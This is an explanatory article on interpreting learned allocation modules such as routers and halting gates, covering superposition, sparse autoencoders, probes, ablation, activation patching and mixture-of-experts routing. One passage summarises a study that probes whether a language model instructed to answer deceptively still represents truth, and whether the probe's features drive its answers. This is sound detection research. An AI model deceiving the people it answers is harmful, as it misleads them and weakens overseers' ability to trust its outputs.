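# Interpreting learned neural-network modules whose internal states do not break down into human concepts

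## Allocation modules and the gap between learned states and human concepts

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure. The procedure determines what the steps compute by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms after training, usually by finding quantities inside the network that match something a person can name, such as "this text is in French".

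Often nothing inside a network neatly matches a human concept. This problem is especially hard for the parts that regulate the rest of the network, for example by selecting which sub-network handles a word or when to stop computing. An engineer who built such a part by hand would know what its internal signals meant, but nobody knows what they mean when the part is produced by training.

### Activations, the residual stream and modules

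Most networks do their work in layers, each of which takes the numbers from earlier layers and computes new ones. An activation is the list of numbers (a vector) that the network computes at one such point while it processes an input. Language models today are nearly all transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token's position. That vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back in, so that at any depth

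stream = embedding + output of layer 1 + output of layer 2 + …

The stream does no computing of its own, but everything the earlier layers pass on has to fit through it. By the middle of a 50-layer transformer, those layers hold about 100 times as many neurons (single computing units) as the stream has dimensions.

A learned module is a distinct part of the network's architecture with weights learned in training. Most modules process content, while an allocation module determines how the network distributes its computation over that content.

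The phrase "meta-cognitive allocation layer" describes this function and is not the standard name of any part. Metacognition is a term from cognitive science for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Recent papers use it for different mechanisms, none of which is a layer of the network that does the reasoning. In *MetaCtrl* (2026), it refers to a separate learned controller that allocates computation as the reasoning unfolds. The "MetaController" in *Think²* (2026) is the same base model that writes the final answer, called an extra time beforehand to decide whether each query needs deliberate reasoning. *Meta-R1* (2025) adds a second language model to supervise the one that reasons.

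The closest existing components to an allocation module are routers and halting gates. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects which of several sub-networks (experts) process each token. A halting gate determines after each round of computation whether to run another. Some designs combine the two functions. In Mixture-of-Depths, which *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reviews, a learned selection gate gives some tokens more computation than others within a fixed budget. Some networks also learn to take more time on hard inputs without a component built for that purpose, so the allocation isn't located in any particular part of the architecture.

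An allocation module's output is easy to interpret. A halting gate, for example, produces a number that means "stop" or "continue" because its designers defined it that way. The activation that pushes the number up or down is harder to interpret. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) notes that during training a halting mechanism also determines which rounds of computation receive a training signal, and so shapes the states from which it later selects an exit.

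### Why training gives no reason for states to match words

Training changes a network's weights to improve a score computed from its output. For a language model, this score (the loss) measures how much probability the model gave to the actual next token. No term in the loss rewards an internal state for matching a human concept.

Many different internal codes can give exactly the same output. Suppose one layer produces the vector h and the next multiplies it by a matrix V. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace h with Mh and V with VM⁻¹, and the next layer still computes VM⁻¹Mh = Vh. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to show that the individual coordinates of a word embedding need not have any meaning, since M can mix them all without changing what the model computes. The argument also covers rotations of the residual stream. If we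 rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it, including a router's weights, each expert gets the same score as before.

Coordinates are not arbitrary in layers that apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and features sometimes line up with them there. Even in the residual stream, the coordinates are less arbitrary than the theory predicts. Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate's updates separately. But this gives no particular reason to expect a coordinate to match a human word.

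Sharkey and colleagues collect direct evidence that trained networks and people often solve the same task differently. Image models tend to recognise an elephant more by the texture of its hide than by its shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a method based on waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

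In *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking*, Wu, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) argue, more hopefully, that a network's activity mirrors regularities in its training data and can be cut into recurring chunks that correspond to concepts. They trained a small recurrent network on letter sequences containing the pattern ABCD, sorted each neuron's activity into a few levels, and found that a look-up table from these levels to letters recovered the input perfectly on test data. When they swapped in another letter's state, the network's prediction shifted accordingly.

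This correction is fair, because a network that predicts text well has to track much of what makes text predictable, and people have names for a good deal of that. However, the experimenters had planted a pattern in the toy sequences, and Wu and colleagues' method for finding named concepts in large models requires knowing in advance where each concept occurs. The argument applies less clearly to allocation modules, because a halting gate's input may concern how far the network's own computation has progressed, which need not correspond to any regularity in the text.

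### Features as directions

Before anyone can look for concepts in an activation, they need some idea of what form a concept would take there. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

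h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

The f's are feature strengths and the w's are directions. The property can depend on the input in any way, however complicated, but only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, has to be linear.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle, which takes two dimensions, and some recurrent networks encode a token's position in nested shells. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, since its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The exact statement of the hypothesis is also unsettled. *From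 Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separates the claim that a feature occupies a single line from the claim that features add and scale.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a testable claim has to specify the model, the place in it, the feature and the data. Their best example is a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes (small models trained to predict a property from activations) reached only 62–75% accuracy when trained to detect black and white pieces, but 99% when trained to detect "my piece" and "your piece". The activations did encode the information linearly, but in terms the researchers had not first thought to use.

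### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

Superposition means storing more features in a vector than the vector has dimensions. A vector with 1,000 numbers can have at most 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so storing more features than that requires directions that overlap. The overlap causes interference, which means that reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others.

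The smallest interesting case fits in a plane. Elhage and colleagues report that when three features are equally important and equally rare, the best way to fit them into two dimensions is an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

We read a feature back by taking the dot product of the state with that feature's direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A common extra step is to set negative results to zero with a function called ReLU.

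| Active features (strength 1) | State | Three dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the interference is all negative and ReLU removes it, so the reading is exact. When two are active, the reading picks out the right pair but at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the state is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no decoder can distinguish an input with all three features from an input with none, because both produce the same state. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths never changes the state.

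The trade-off is worthwhile because the features are rarely active. If each of three features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is active about 13.5% of the time, and two or more are active only about 0.7% of the time. If each is active on half of all inputs, two or more are active half the time, and the code is close to useless.

The example also shows that features can be stored linearly even when a linear reader can't recover them accurately, a distinction that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) formalizes. The state is a linear sum, yet the raw dot products are wrong in every row of the table except the last. Shi and colleagues measure the effect in an even smaller case, where two independent on-off features share one dimension in opposite directions. The best linear reader explains only half the variation in each feature, however rare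 the features are, while a reader with a ReLU approaches a perfect score as they get rarer. A poor result from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

The triangle's first coordinate equals f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2, so it rises with one feature and falls with two others that may be unrelated to it. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features like this, and most neurons in large language models seem to be polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation. Another is that the features have perpendicular directions that do not line up with the neurons. Shi and colleagues give the example of two neurons that represent two features. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features still do not overlap, and rotating back recovers the original code exactly.

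### The sparse autoencoder

If features outnumber dimensions, a method for finding them has to return more directions than there are dimensions. Older statistical tools such as principal component analysis cannot; on the triangle they would return two. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common answer. It is a second, small network, trained on activations collected from the first, with two steps:

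- The encoder computes z = ReLU(Uh + b), where h is the activation and z is a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero.
- The decoder computes ĥ = Dz + c, an attempt to rebuild h as a sum of a few columns of D plus a constant vector c.

In the basic version, training adjusts U, b, D and c to make this loss small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity in z, with λ setting how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Training keeps the columns of D at length one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging D. These columns form the dictionary, and each is a candidate feature direction. A researcher then looks at the inputs that make an entry of z large and tries to say what they have in common. Careful authors call these entries latents because they may not match the network's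 own features.

On the triangle, an SAE whose three dictionary columns were w₁, w₂ and w₃ would exactly reconstruct every state with one active feature. But the loss measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not whether the latents match the features. A wider dictionary could add a fourth column pointing at (1/2, √3/2) and reconstruct the two-feature state with a single active latent, which would then stand for "first and second together". Researchers still disagree about whether such a latent is a discovery or an artefact of the method.

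### Four ways a state can be hard to read

A state can resist reading for several reasons, and more than one can hold at once:

- Several concepts share one part, as in the triangle, so that no single number in the activation stands for any of them.
- The state tracks something for which people have no name, so nobody thinks to train a probe for it, and the examples that activate a latent suggest no label.
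- The researcher has chosen the wrong unit, for instance a single neuron when the content lies along a direction across many neurons, or a single direction when it lies on a circle.
- The content that a researcher can read off is not what the network uses, because information can sit in an activation without any later step depending on it.

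## What a probe has to show: a small worked example

A researcher who suspects that an allocation module tracks some property of its input, such as difficulty, will usually start by training a probe. Probes take little compute and often succeed, but their success is hard to interpret because the module may not use the information the probe reads. A module whose whole state is two numbers can show how a perfect probe can support a false account, and which further tests would expose the mistake.

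### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the linear probe as a way of comparing the layers of image classifiers. They likened it to a thermometer, since it takes a reading without affecting the network. The researcher runs the trained network on many inputs, saves the activation h at one point each time, and labels each input with the property of interest. The probe then computes

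p = softmax(Wh + c)

where W is a matrix, c is a list of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and c and leaves the network alone. For a property with two values, the probe comes down to a weighted sum: it predicts "yes" when w·h + c is above zero, where w is a single direction in activation space.

High accuracy on held-out inputs proves that a weighted sum can recover the property at that point in the network, which is a stronger claim than that the information is present somewhere. Alain and Bengio found that probes on the image classifier ResNet-50 improved almost steadily with depth, from 99% error at the input to 31% at the last block they probed. No layer can add information about the input that earlier layers lost, so the probes improved because the layers made information already in the pixels easier for a linear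 readout to recover.

A probe can be highly accurate even if training did not put the property in the network. Alain and Bengio also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and the random weights alone reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. High accuracy also doesn't prove that anything later in the network uses the property, which is usually what we need to know about an allocation module.

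### A module with two numbers

Suppose an allocation module has the state (a, b). The first number, a, is +1 if the input is hard and −1 if it is easy. The second, b, is +1 if the input is long and −1 if it is short. Half of all inputs are hard, half are long, and 90% are either both hard and long or both easy and short. The module gives an input extra computation whenever b is positive, regardless of a.

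| Input | State (a, b) | Share of inputs | Extra computation | Decision matches difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and long | (+1, +1) | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Hard and short | (+1, −1) | 5% | No | No |
| Easy and long | (−1, +1) | 5% | Yes | No |
| Easy and short | (−1, −1) | 45% | No | Yes |

Suppose a researcher can see the states and decisions but not the rule, and guesses that the module gives more computation to hard inputs. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) and no offset recovers difficulty with 100% accuracy. The module's decisions match difficulty on 90% of inputs. The researcher would naturally conclude that the module detects hard inputs and occasionally gets one wrong.

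Two interventions show that this account is false. Setting a to zero on every input changes no decision, and flipping the sign of b changes every decision. A probe can decode both difficulty and length, but the module uses only length to make its decisions.

Changing the data also shows this. On new inputs where length and difficulty are independent, each row of the table covers 25% of cases, and the module's decisions match difficulty only 50% of the time, which is chance. The probe still scores 100% on these inputs because *a* still holds the difficulty. A researcher who tested only the probe on the new data would therefore miss the problem. Finding it requires testing what the account predicts about the module's decisions.

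Length explains every supposed mistake in the original data, because each one is either a hard short input that got no extra computation or an easy long input that did. But nobody would sort the mistakes by length without first considering length as an alternative explanation, and in a real module with thousands of dimensions, many properties may correlate with difficulty.

### Control tasks and description length

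A probe has weights of its own, so it may have learned the task by itself with little help from the structure of the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this and tried it on ELMo, an older language model. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary receives a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

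selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 points of accuracy could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Measuring selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but clearly less selective.

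A control should match the shortcuts a probe could use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has one fixed label in the control, so the best control probe is a pure memoriser and the task hardly resembles language. The probes in the more recent *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. Earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on the main layers beat this control, by an average of about 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model on a scale from 0 to 1. For an allocation module, the shortcuts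 to control for would include token identity, position and the number of rounds already run.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs as well as how well it does. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels at full cost. Both then train the same probe on that block, and its predictions shorten the message for the next block. They repeat this on growing portions of the data. With K possible labels, the total number of bits is

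L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on everything up to block i. If a few examples are enough to reveal the rule, the total is short. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control, which looks close, but the codes took 96 and 515 kilobits. On the layer below, accuracy was higher on the random labels than on the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%). The code lengths still came out in the right order, at 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones.

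In the toy module, difficulty passes both tests easily. The state has only four possible values, so with many different inputs a probe cannot memorise random labels and scores about 50% on the control. That gives a selectivity of 50 points, the maximum for a balanced yes-or-no property. The code is also short, because a few examples are enough to determine the rule. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. In the toy module they do, but neither test involves the module's decisions.

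### Ablation and amnesic probing

To find out what a module uses, we have to change its state. Ablation replaces part of the state with an uninformative value, usually zero or the average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, since zero is not a special value for a network. For a, the average is zero, so the two methods are the same. But the choice of replacement value can matter a lot, as it does for b. Zeroing b stops all extra computation and so changes half of the decisions, while flipping b changes all of them.

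Deleting the direction a probe reads does not necessarily remove the property from the model's states. Setting a to zero makes the old probe useless, but a new probe trained on the ablated states recovers difficulty from b with 90% accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) concludes that the effect of deleting a single probe direction cannot show whether a model needs the property, and recommends retraining the probe on the ablated activations before interpreting the result. In every pretrained model it covers, the layer where a probe performed best was not the layer where deleting its direction did the most damage.

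In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the deletion. They train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, and train another on what remains, until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. They then check how the model's behaviour has changed.

In the toy module, the first pass removes a. Because b still predicts difficulty, the second pass removes b as well. The module then never grants extra computation, and half of its decisions change, which misleadingly makes difficulty look important. Elazar and colleagues warn that removal can take correlated properties with it, and they use two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. In a two-dimensional state, that also removes everything, so the damage is not evidence about difficulty. The other control gives the property back to the later layers and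 retrains them. With difficulty restored, a retrained module could reproduce at most 90% of the original decisions, so the removal must have taken out something besides difficulty.

They applied the method to BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. These are some of their results for unmasked text, in percent:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy beforehand | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
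|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Phrase starts behave like the toy module's a. A probe detects them with accuracy well above the 59% that guessing would achieve, but removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so the result applies only to the layer they tested. They count grammatical relations as important, but I put little weight on that result because the method removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage.

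### Activation patching

Ablation disturbs everything that a part of the state carries. Activation patching can be more selective, because the replacement comes from a real run on a chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of finding where a model recalls that the Colosseum is in Rome:

1. Choose two similar prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
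2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one.
4. See how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for other activations.

Patching tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Suppose one input to the toy module is hard and long, and the other is easy and short. Copying the whole state from one to the other changes the decision, but this doesn't show whether difficulty or length is responsible, because both differ. Copying a alone changes nothing, while copying b alone changes the decision. If the researcher could patch only the whole state, two short inputs, one hard and one easy, would be a better pair.

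The direction of copying also matters. Suppose the module allocated extra computation only when a and b were both positive. Copying either number from a hard long input into an easy short one would have no effect, because the other number would still be negative. Copying either number in the opposite direction would stop the extra computation. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the reverse direction tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither implies the other. Some models also have backup parts that become active when a researcher disables the main one, which makes the main one look less important than it is.

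Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) calculate how much it misses when each site's output feeds the next linearly. A cubic polynomial in two site values has 10 coefficients, and patching the sites separately can determine only 7 of them. With five sites, it can determine 16 of 56. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, separate patching never completely missed an interaction of this kind, but in 171 of those runs the predicted interaction showed up more than ten times as strongly when they patched both sites together.

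It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Kadu and colleagues tested one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small directly and found that, in the median run, changing an earlier part altered the effect of a later part by only 2.62% of its typical size. They call this result exploratory.

### The logit lens

A probe needs labels, and so somebody has to think of the property first. The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. A transformer produces its output by normalising the final residual stream and multiplying it by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The lens applies the same operation to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the later layers had added nothing:

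LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U

On GPT-2, the word rankings move more or less steadily towards the final answer as depth increases. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found the lens much less reliable on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked word was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words, and at most layers its average word distribution differed from the model's real one by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. One cause of the lens's errors is that what later layers add does not average out to zero, and another is that features shift direction from layer to layer.

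Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and an offset d for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + d)

It is trained to match the model's own final output, so its training does not reward learning human labels that the model never used. But it does require training, and like the logit lens, it can return only words.

That is a serious limit for allocation modules, whose states may represent things that no token expresses. The same trick might still work with the module's own readout in place of W_U, for example by applying a halting gate's weights to earlier states. In the toy module this would return b, the number that matters, but without a label, so the researcher would still have to work out that b is length.

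### A truth probe whose closest features do little

In the toy module, the number the probe reads has no effect. Real cases can be less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google. Even when they instructed the model to answer deceptively, the probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly (0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

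They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by gradient, meaning how much a slight change in a feature's strength shifts the model's output toward "True" or "False". The two rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. To see which features affected behaviour, they removed sets of 16 and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

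| Features removed (16 each) | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model kept giving valid answers, so the flips were not a sign of general breakdown. The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's reading more than three times as far as the features high in both rankings did, but they flipped half as many answers.

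The paper's title is stronger than this result supports. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. Picking features by angle alone failed, but the most effective set in the table also came from the probe, after Tiwari and colleagues took into account how strongly each feature fires as well as its angle.

In a run on 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings flipped 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model honest. On held-out data, the gap between these features and those that only the probe ranked highly narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. These results come from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

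### How powerful a probe should be

A linear probe misses properties that a state encodes nonlinearly. Suppose the toy module allocated extra computation when difficulty and length had opposite signs. The state contains this information, since the product ab is negative exactly when the signs differ, but no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from the other two points. If all four combinations are equally common, the best linear probe scores 75%, while a probe that can multiply a and b scores 100%. Superposition can also make a linear probe fail, as it did with the three features in a plane.

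A more flexible probe can badly mislead researchers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that flexibility causes trouble even for causal abstraction, a method built on interventions that compares a network with a proposed algorithm. An alignment map (a reversible function) re-expresses the network's activations so that certain coordinates stand for the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between inputs and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This should be a stricter test than probing, because it checks whether the network uses the variables as well as whether they can be decoded.

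Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network that meets five conditions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, that any output can still be reached from every layer, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, a powerful enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer itself, and select an activation that produces that answer.

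They also trained such maps in practice. The task was to read a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and name the recipient. With a flexible map, the proposed algorithm perfectly fitted language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout the model's training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once training had finished.

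The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data, and Sutter and colleagues themselves call it extreme overfitting. The trained maps still worked on held-out sentences, but they failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training set. An ordinary held-out set is therefore too weak a test, just as more inputs with the usual 90% agreement would never expose the false account of the toy module. The new inputs have to differ from the old ones in a way that breaks the shortcut.

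Another response is to stay with linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a causal variable with a nonlinear code, which suggests that this restriction may exclude little in those models. Small recurrent networks do have nonlinear codes, though, and I see no strong reason to assume that allocation modules are more like large language models than like small recurrent networks. Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some of them link causally unrelated features into a pathway that imitates the proposed variable. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

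A third option is to fit the probe without labels, so that it cannot learn the researcher's categories. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) sorted the activations of a frozen video model into eight symbols this way. The mix of symbols differed reliably between kinds of action, but the symbols carried at most 0.117 of a possible 3 bits of information about the kind of action. Avoiding labels removed one source of error, but the remaining signal was weak and still has to be interpreted.

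I prefer to start with a linear probe and accept a more flexible one only if it also predicts behaviour on new kinds of input.

### A protocol for an unknown allocation module

1. Record the module's inputs, states and decisions together, for every token and every round of computation.
2. List rival explanations before fitting anything. For a router or a halting gate, these include token identity, position, input length and the number of rounds already run.
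3. Fit linear probes for each item on the list and for the decision itself. Use control labels that preserve the likely shortcuts, and report selectivity or code length beside accuracy. For latent reasoning, a matched control model can also help.
4. Intervene. After an ablation, refit the probe to check that the property has gone, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. Patch between inputs that differ in only one item on the list, and patch some sites together.
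5. Write down what each explanation predicts for inputs on which the listed properties no longer go together, then run the module on them. Score the predictions against its decisions.
6. Report what is left unexplained. In the toy module, difficulty fails to account for 10% of decisions on the original inputs and 50% on the new ones, while length accounts for all of them. A real module will probably leave a remainder under every explanation on the list, and that is where to look for a property that nobody has named.

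## Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Routers are the most common allocation modules in today's language models, and in one way the easiest to study, because a single matrix fully specifies how a router turns an activation into a decision. It is hard, however, to say what the tokens sent to the same expert have in common.

### From activation to experts

In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with a set of experts. In Mixtral (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*), each layer has eight experts and runs two of them on each token, so a token uses about 13 billion of the model's 47 billion weights.

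For a token with activation h, the layer works as follows:

1. The router multiplies h by a matrix with one row per expert. This gives each expert a logit sᵢ = rᵢ·h, where rᵢ is that expert's row.
2. Softmax turns the logits into weights: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).
3. The k experts with the largest weights process the token, and the others do not run.
4. The layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs, Σ gᵢEᵢ(h), to the residual stream.

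Suppose four experts have logits 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. The softmax weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the layer's output is 0.64E₁(h) + 0.24E₂(h). Mixtral picks the top two logits first and applies softmax only to those, so it chooses the same experts but weights them 0.73 and 0.27.

Without some correction, training tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss to the language-model loss. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, give its standard form:

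L_balance = N Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is expert i's share of the assignments in a batch, and Pᵢ is its average softmax weight. The loss is 1 when all experts are used equally. If k were 1 and one expert received every token with a weight near 1, the loss would be close to N. A newer method drops this loss and adds a bias to each logit when picking the top k. After each batch, training raises the bias of experts that received less than an equal share of the assignments and lowers it for those that received more.

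Nothing in either method rewards an expert for covering a subject.

### The search for subject experts

People expected experts to specialize by subject, partly because of the name and partly because of how the models work. A model that runs a small fraction of its weights on each token can do well only if it runs the right ones, which suggests one expert for medicine, another for law and so on. Early studies of multilingual models had also found experts that mostly handled particular languages.

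Jiang and colleagues looked for subject experts in Mixtral by counting how often each expert ran on different parts of the Pile, a large collection of texts. The counts were very similar for ArXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, and differed slightly only for a set of computer-generated mathematics problems. Routing depended more on the form of the text. In Python code, the word "self" and indentation were each often sent to the same expert. In a middle layer, neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert about 24–28% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) likewise found no topic specialisation in a model that routed token by token.

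In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the questions of a standard exam-style benchmark into nine fields and compared each field's most heavily weighted experts. In each of three models, an average of about 87% of the experts in either of two fields' sets were in both sets. But they normally recorded the routing only at the last token of a question, so if the questions all ended with the same formatting, the overlap would look larger than it is.

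Other models do show subject patterns. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) cite the developers' reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3, in which texts from different domains activate different experts. They suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts probably began as copies of a layer from an ordinary model. They argue that because a router is linear, tokens with similar activations must get similar logits, so any specialisation comes from how earlier layers arrange the activations. At the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open-weight model, the word "apple" went to largely the same experts in everyday and programming contexts, but the overlap shrank in later layers. On this view, explaining a router is at least as hard as explaining the residual stream.

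### Two hypotheses about what an expert covers

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, start from a counting problem. Text contains far more fine-grained categories, which they call micro-domains, than a layer has experts. Anatomy and diseases, for instance, are micro-domains of medicine. Several micro-domains therefore have to share each expert, and there are two accounts of which ones do:

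- Under the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis, related micro-domains share an expert, so one coherent description covers everything the expert handles.
- Under the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, unrelated micro-domains share an expert, so an accurate description has to be a list.

The router's arithmetic allows both. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, h = Σ fⱼwⱼ, then expert i's logit is

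sᵢ = Σ fⱼ(rᵢ·wⱼ)

and each feature raises or lowers the logit separately. Suppose an expert's row is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, one for injuries and one for electronic components. A token with only the injury feature and a token with only the electronics feature, each at strength 1, both get a logit of 1.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect the superposed version. The first is interference. Just as features that are rarely active together can share dimensions, computations that are rarely needed together may be able to share an expert. Few tokens need both medical and electronic processing, but many need both anatomy and diseases. This is plausible, but it overlooks a disadvantage of separating related micro-domains. They may need some of the same computation, and an expert that handled both could reuse its weights.

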